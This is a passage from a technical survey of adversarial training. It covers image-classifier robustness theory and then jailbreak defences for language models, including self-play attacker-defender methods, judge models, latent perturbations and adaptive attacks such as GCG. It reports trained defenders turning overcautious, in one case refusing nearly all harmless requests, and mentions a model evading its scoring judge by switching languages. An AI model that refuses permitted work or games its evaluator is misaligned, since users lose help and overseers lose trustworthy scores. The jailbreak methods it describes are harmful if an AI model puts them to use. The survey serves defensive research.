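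The theorem bounds L_A, not L*, so its guarantee covers only the attack used in training. If A leaves every image unchanged, the theorem bounds only the ordinary training loss. This limitation matters in practice. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a network against FGSM on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, it classified 94.2% of the test images correctly under FGSM, but none under a stronger attack.

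The bound is also useless unless some robust network exists near the starting point. Gao and colleagues prove that one does if the network is wide enough, but the width may have to grow exponentially with the number of input values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove this exponential dependence for two-layer networks with the standard ReLU activation, max(0, z), when the training images are well separated. They scale each image to length 1. If any two images are at least δ apart and the attacker can move each by at most ρ, the separation is

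γ = δ(δ − 2ρ)

For n training images in d dimensions, the required network width is polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ). At this width, the adversarial training loop reaches a training loss of at most ε under the attack it uses, without any projection.

Their proof builds a robust function in which each training image contributes its label to nearby inputs and almost nothing elsewhere. A low-degree polynomial approximates this sharp cut-off, and a sufficiently wide network can represent the polynomial with weights near the starting point. The nearly linear approximation of the network also has to hold for all inputs, since the attacker can choose any permitted input. Zhang and colleagues show that the approximation is so unlikely to fail at any one input that it almost certainly holds on a fine grid of inputs, then extend the result to the inputs in between.

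The bound depends heavily on the separation. Points spread at random in high dimensions are about 1.22 apart, so for ρ = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is only about 0.7. If two images are just 0.2 apart, the exponent rises to 50, and for 50,000 images and ε = 0.1 the quantity (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 10²⁸⁵. In a sample of CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found very few images with such close neighbours, and one could leave those images out of the training set.

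Both papers prove low loss only on the training images, so the network may still fail on new ones. Gao and colleagues also show why robust networks may have to be larger. If a set of classifiers can fit any labels on n well-separated points in d dimensions, and keep those labels throughout a ball around each point, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd. If the classifiers only have to fit the points themselves, order n log n is enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million and n log n is about 540,000, ignoring constants. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to predict the same class for every image, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered images well.

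### When best responses never settle

The regret argument requires the network to change gradually. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies training without this restriction. In each round, the attacker finds the worst alterations for the current model, and the learner retrains the model from scratch on them. The paper proves that this process can continue forever without converging, even for a linear classifier.

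The classifier predicts a label y of 1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Training minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus a penalty on large weights. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker can change each feature by up to a fixed amount. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| exceeds this amount, and non-robust otherwise.

Suppose there are three features, equal to 4y, y and y, and the attacker's budget is 2. The first feature is robust, since it still has the right sign after any permitted change. The other two are not. With a penalty of ½‖w‖², training on the unaltered features gives weights of about (0.22, 0.06, 0.06). The worst attack lowers every feature by 2y, which makes them 2y, −y and −y. From then on, the two players alternate between two states:

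| Features after the attack | Model trained on them | Its score under the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| (2y, −y, −y) | (0.33, −0.17, −0.17) | −0.33y |
| (2y, 3y, 3y) | (0.09, 0.14, 0.14) | −0.09y |

When the model gives the non-robust features negative weights, the attacker adds 2y to those features, and retraining makes the weights positive. The attacker then shifts the features the other way, and retraining makes the weights negative again. Both models misclassify every example under attack. The original model would have classified every example correctly, with a score of 0.33y.

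An equilibrium exists, but to reach it the attacker must change the features by less than it is allowed to. If it lowers the second and third features by only y, they become zero and carry no information. The best model is then (0.5, 0, 0), which classifies every example correctly under any permitted attack. Since this model ignores the last two features, the attacker cannot gain by changing them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium model is unique and gives non-robust features zero weight.

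A model that responds fully to the latest attack has no regret bound like OGD's, so the cycle does not contradict that bound. OGD's guarantee applies if the model instead takes one small gradient step after each attack, because the loss in this game is convex in the weights for fixed alterations. With suitable step sizes, the average weights in the example then approach (0.5, 0, 0).

Balcan and colleagues compare the alternating loop with a method that directly minimises the worst-case loss, which it computes from a formula for the worst attack on a linear model. On artificial data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, the alternating loop had 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. The direct method had 70% accuracy in both cases.

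In another experiment, linear models learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. When both methods took one gradient step per round, their accuracy under attack was similar. With a second step before the attacker responded, the alternating loop's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with a third by almost 20. The regret argument would suggest this pattern, because the two methods compute the same gradient when they take one step per round, but further steps bring the alternating loop closer to a full best response. The loop of Mądry and colleagues also takes only one step per attack, so the cycling result shows the risk of fitting each set of altered images too closely but does not prove that their loop fails.

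### Giving the attacker a different objective

So far, both players have used the same loss. Classifiers are judged by their error rate, but each error is either 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero wherever it is defined and gradient methods cannot use it. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitute is suitable for training the network but not for choosing the attacks.

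Up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the number of errors. Raising an upper bound, however, need not cause any errors. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two alterations:

- The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the prediction is still correct.
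- The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the prediction is wrong.

An attacker that maximises the cross-entropy picks the first and fails.

Robey and colleagues instead let the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means the network misclassifies the image. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the alteration with the largest margin. If every search finds its true maximum, BETA finds an error whenever one exists. The network still minimises the cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

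*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* claims that using the cross-entropy for both players "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong. Whenever the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.069, permitted attacks can therefore cause errors on at most 10% of the images. The objection matters when this loss stays high, as it does on CIFAR-10, or when the attack does not find the true maximum of the loss.

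The regret argument still works when the attacker and the network have different objectives. The network's regret bound limits its average cross-entropy on the altered images, whatever the attacker maximises. Since BETA's alterations cause an error whenever one is possible, the bound also limits the average worst-case error rate. As before, the argument requires an exact attack and a network with low regret.

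In practice, the main benefit of BETA appeared late in training. Robey and colleagues trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and tested them with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Attack used in training | No attack, best network | APGD, best network | APGD, last network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
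| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Robustness often peaks partway through training and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 39.9%, while that of the network trained with 10 steps of BETA stayed between 45% and 46%. BETA has little benefit if the network with the highest validation accuracy during training is kept, and it also runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one.

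In tests on nine leading models, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. A targeted version of APGD, which also aims at particular wrong classes, did at least as well as BETA on all nine. The results therefore support trying each wrong class separately more than they support BETA in particular. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter drawn from the paper, repeats the case for a non-zero-sum game.

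### Attacks on the whole distribution

The attack becomes tractable if a penalty replaces the fixed budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lets the attacker change the distribution of the data, within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If movement is measured as the squared distance each example moves, the attacker can alter a few images a lot or many images a little.

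For a penalty λ, the attacker replaces each training example z₀ with the z that maximises

l(w, z) − λ‖z − z₀‖²

If the loss is smooth in z and λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The expression is then concave, so gradient steps can find its global maximum. This satisfies the requirement for a near-optimal attack, which PGD cannot guarantee for a deep network. The loss is still not convex in the weights.

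The penalty also leads to a certificate. Let Φ be the average of these maxima over the data. For any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the data, the expected loss is at most

Φ + λρ

This holds because an altered example's loss exceeds the example's maximum penalised loss by at most the penalty, and the average penalty is at most λρ. For example, suppose every data point is z₀ = 1, the loss is z² and λ = 3. The maximum is at z = 1.5, where the loss is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.75, so Φ is 1.5. For ρ = 0.25, the certificate is 1.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.25. Moving every point to 1.5 uses the whole budget and gives a loss of 2.25, so the certificate is exact here.

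The certificate applies to any weights, however the network was trained, as long as one can compute the maxima. Sinha and colleagues also account for sampling error in the training data, so they can certify the loss on the population. They claim only "moderate levels of robustness" because larger budgets require smaller penalties, and too small a penalty destroys the concavity. They report that their method matches or outperforms heuristic methods against imperceptible alterations. The certificate limits the average loss under a budget shared across images, so it does not directly show how many images the network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change every pixel of every image by up to 8.

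### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, and to 64.2% when the attacker had to prepare the alterations on a separately trained copy of the network.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the same budget but tests every network with AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues list a large 2023 network by Wang and co-authors that reached 70.7% on this test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported that training with more computing power improved on that result by about 3 percentage points, to roughly 74%. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget from the leaderboard, all from 2018 to 2024, so the 2024 result may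 still be the record there.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* fits scaling laws to the results and estimates that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training images. That would take 25,000 H100 or MI300 chips about 3,000 years. The estimate assumes current methods, so a better algorithm could change it.

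In a small study for the same paper, people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed most of the others so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark still counts a network's answer as correct if it gives the original label for such an image, even though a person would call that answer a mistake.

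## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a user can often get an answer by wording the request differently. Such an attack is called a jailbreak. Adversarial training against jailbreaks has the same min-max form as the training of image classifiers:

minimise over w the average over s of the maximum over a in A(s) of E ℓ(s, d)

Here s is a request, A(s) is the set of texts a that an attacker could send in its place, d is the response that a model with weights w samples given a, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the harm. The attack set and the loss are much harder to define for text than for images.

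### The attack set and the judge

*MixAT* (2025) describes attacks that rephrase the request, append a string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), or shift the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model) within a ball of fixed radius. Only the embedding attack resembles the image problem. Gradient methods do not apply directly to text because tokenisation is not differentiable, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so any search covers only a tiny part of them. The set of rephrasings has no clear boundary, because someone has to decide whether a new wording still asks for the same thing.

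In most current methods, a language model makes that decision, and a model also scores the response. Any guarantee therefore applies to harm as the scoring model measures it, and training may exploit that model's mistakes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the defending model no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages would be an easy way to evade the scoring model.

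The loss also has to penalise needless refusals, because a model could otherwise minimise it by refusing everything. Training therefore includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on Linux.

### Training on a fixed collection of attacks

The simplest design is to collect attacks before training and teach the model to respond safely to them. Nothing the model does affects the collection, so this adversary is oblivious. An attacker model with frozen weights is oblivious too, even if it writes new attacks throughout training.

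Unlike a regret bound, a low training loss on one collection of attacks applies only to that collection. If the attacks are drawn independently from a distribution, statistical bounds extend the result to new attacks from that distribution, but a real attacker has no reason to use the same one.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on fixed prompts soon gave harmless responses to nearly all of them. On disguised requests from the public WildJailbreak collection, one such model still gave harmful responses 51.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% before training. The rate was 27.2% when the same model trained against attacks it wrote itself. However, the fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests, so part of the difference may come from seeing any disguised requests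 during training.

Training against a frozen attacker is a fairer baseline, and the evidence from this comparison is mixed. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, found that letting the attacker learn lowered the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, found the opposite, with a rate of 12.7% for a frozen attacker and 19.8% for a learning one. But in another test, the model trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless questions, while the one trained against the learning attacker answered 94.5%. The first model had become more cautious in general, which lowers the harm rate without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

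### Perturbing internal representations

Latent adversarial training makes gradient steps possible again by attacking vectors inside the network instead of the text. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements from a personality inventory:

1. Find a change to the model's internal vectors that pushes it towards agreeing with an undesirable statement.
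2. Update the weights so that the model disagrees despite the change.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies norm-bounded perturbations to the activations at the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B.

The attacker computes its change for the current weights, so it moves last, as in the image-classifier loop. The regret bound for gradient descent also fails to apply here, because the loss is not convex in the weights. The available theory concerns much simpler models. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies a model with linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to relate tokens to one another. If training perturbs m examples in the prompt and the attacker later perturbs n, the bound on the error depends on √n/m. Training with ten perturbed examples therefore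 keeps the bound at the same order against an attacker who perturbs 100. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses perturbed embeddings, also in a linear self-attention model.

Even a perfect guarantee for the ball would carry over to text only if the ball contained the internal vectors that real attacks produce. A ball large enough for this may also contain the vectors of harmless requests, and training would then teach the model to refuse those requests too. When Liu and colleagues tested the method of *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), it removed nearly all harmful responses, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the method only as a baseline, so other settings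 might have done better.

*SecPO* (2026) compares perturbed embeddings with ordinary text in training against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In six configurations with perturbed embeddings, between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded after training, compared with 1.8% after the same training on fixed text. The paper's other experiments use text attacks, since real attackers supply text. With its main method, a search for effective injections rarely succeeded after about 30 training steps. The search is over text, as a real attacker's would be, but it only approximates a best response, so it could fail even if an effective injection exists.

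### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model learns to attack and defend:

1. As the attacker, the model receives a plain request and rewrites it, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look dangerous.
2. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten request and responds.
3. A classifier called WildGuard labels the harmfulness of the request, the harmfulness of the response, and whether the response is a refusal.
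4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights, with opposite rewards for the two roles.

In the idealised game, the defender minimises the expected loss and the attacker maximises it. The loss is 1 for a harmful response, 0 for a refusal, and at most 0 for other safe responses. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If the defender responded harmfully to some prompt, an attacker could cause a loss of 1 by always sending it, so the equilibrium attacker must cause at least that much loss. The defender could then lower its loss to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

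The proof assumes that the defender's response to each prompt is deterministic. If the defender samples its responses at random, the proof limits only the expected loss. A defender that responds harmfully to some prompt 1% of the time, and otherwise has a loss of −0.5, has an expected loss of −0.485. This is lower than the loss for a refusal, so the proof does not rule out such a defender.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. Sharing weights further weakens the link between the theorem and training, because an update to the attacker also changes the defender, while the definition of equilibrium considers changes by one player at a time. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one model in both roles, with opposite rewards based on a judge's score from 1 to 5. If the two rewards had equal weight, their sum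 would be the same whatever the model did, so the model could learn only because each role's update treats the other role as fixed.

Self-RedTeam did reduce harmful responses in practice. The table shows their percentage on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 21.4 |

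These versions were also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities, which is why the 14B model's result here is worse than the 27.2% above. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" comes from plain harmful requests, where Llama's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Letting the defender learn also kept the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

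### Separate models with different goals

Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and defender as separate models in a method called AdvGame. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender. They also argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good answer to a harmless request nor a good way to deflect a harmful one. In AdvGame, the attacker therefore gains only if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

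The judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at this than at giving scores. Each player's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from its original model. During training, the attacks and responses come from moving averages of each model's recent weights. This resembles averaged play, but the guarantee for averaged play does not apply to deep networks.

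On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame lowered the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. On the fixed jailbreaks in HarmBench, another public test, AdvGame lowered the rate from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame used much more computation, running for up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four processors of the same type. Llama 3.1 8B became less useful after AdvGame, answering 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

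Training the attacker mattered less than two other parts of the method. Freezing the attacker raised the HarmBench rate only from 4.7% to 5.1%. Scoring responses one at a time raised it to 14.1%, and generating text from the latest weights instead of the moving average raised it to 19.9%.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose its response to every input separately. For any given prompt, the best response does not depend on how the attacker chose the prompt. The result does not cover real networks, which use the same weights for all prompts, so improving the response to one prompt may worsen the response to another.

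MAGIC uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. Every response it might give then scores at least as well as a refusal and is therefore safe. This rules out the defender that is harmful 1% of the time. But the proof does not depend on the attacker, because it assumes that the defender already responds optimally, which is what training is supposed to teach it. In practice the attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender learns from, and the theorem does not show that the attacker will find the important ones. Wen and colleagues say that the exact equilibrium is generally intractable to compute, so they update the two models in turn instead.

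The guarantee for randomised solutions does not require convexity, but it requires both players to have low regret and applies only to a defender drawn at random from all rounds of training. None of these papers proves low regret for its models, and each evaluates a single trained defender.

### Collapsing attacks and forgotten defences

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe MAGIC's equilibrium as idealised. In actual training, they note, the attacker may settle on a few tactics and the defender may forget how to resist earlier ones. They tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its average success rate was 43.9% after 150 steps and 14.3% after 300, compared with 33.5% for the untrained attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who also update attacker and defender in turn, found that the attacks became less varied during training and that two recent remedies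 did not solve the problem.

Forgetting resembles the cycling in simpler games. DACE deals with it by keeping successful attacks and training the defender on a mixture of old and new ones. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated success rate is

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success, which gives an estimated success rate of 2/3. After three successes and one failure, the estimate is the same but less uncertain. DACE draws a random value from the probability distribution behind each estimate and selects the attacks with the highest values, so it sometimes retests uncertain attacks. It shrinks the counts of successes and failures by 10% each round because old results are less informative about the current defender. To keep the attacker from collapsing to a few kinds of attack, DACE also rewards it for using rare combinations of 12 kinds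 of harm and 10 styles of attack.

On WildJailbreak, DACE lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 6.8%, compared with the 19.8% reported for MAGIC. Attacks that used several messages remained much more successful. With ten strategies per request, they got a harmful response to 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9% before training. DACE trains only on single messages, and the idealised guarantee does not cover conversations that the game leaves out.

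### What a fixed attack set can show

A benchmark of fixed prompts is an oblivious adversary, and usually a weak one, because nobody designed it for the model being tested. HarmBench's jailbreaks, for example, come from attacks on other models. If 15 of 320 such prompts succeed, the success rate on similar prompts is about 4.7%, give or take 2.3 percentage points. This proves that the model is vulnerable, but one can infer little from the 305 failures about prompts written specifically for it.

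Attackers that adapt to a model generally succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with PAIR and TAP, which revise readable prompts in response to the model's answers, and GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings that are often unreadable. The figures are percentages of successful attacks:

| Training | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
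|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

AdvGame looks much safer than Self-RedTeam on the fixed jailbreaks but does slightly worse against GCG. Its training covers only readable attacks. The adaptive results are only lower bounds on the worst case, since a better search might find more successful attacks.

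Beating the training opponent also does not show that a model is safe. On HarmBench, DACE's attackers succeeded against defenders from the same round in at most 3.4% of cases, but AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack method from outside DACE, succeeded in 22.8% to 42.8%, depending on the model.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. The Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame papers use different judges, and before any adversarial training the reported rate for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak is 86.4% in the first, 70.1% in the second and 69.6% in the third. All three methods also take their training requests from WildJailbreak's plain prompts, so its disguised prompts test them less independently than attacks from other sources would.

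Comparing two defences against real attackers requires letting the attackers adapt to each defence separately, as in the definition of policy regret.
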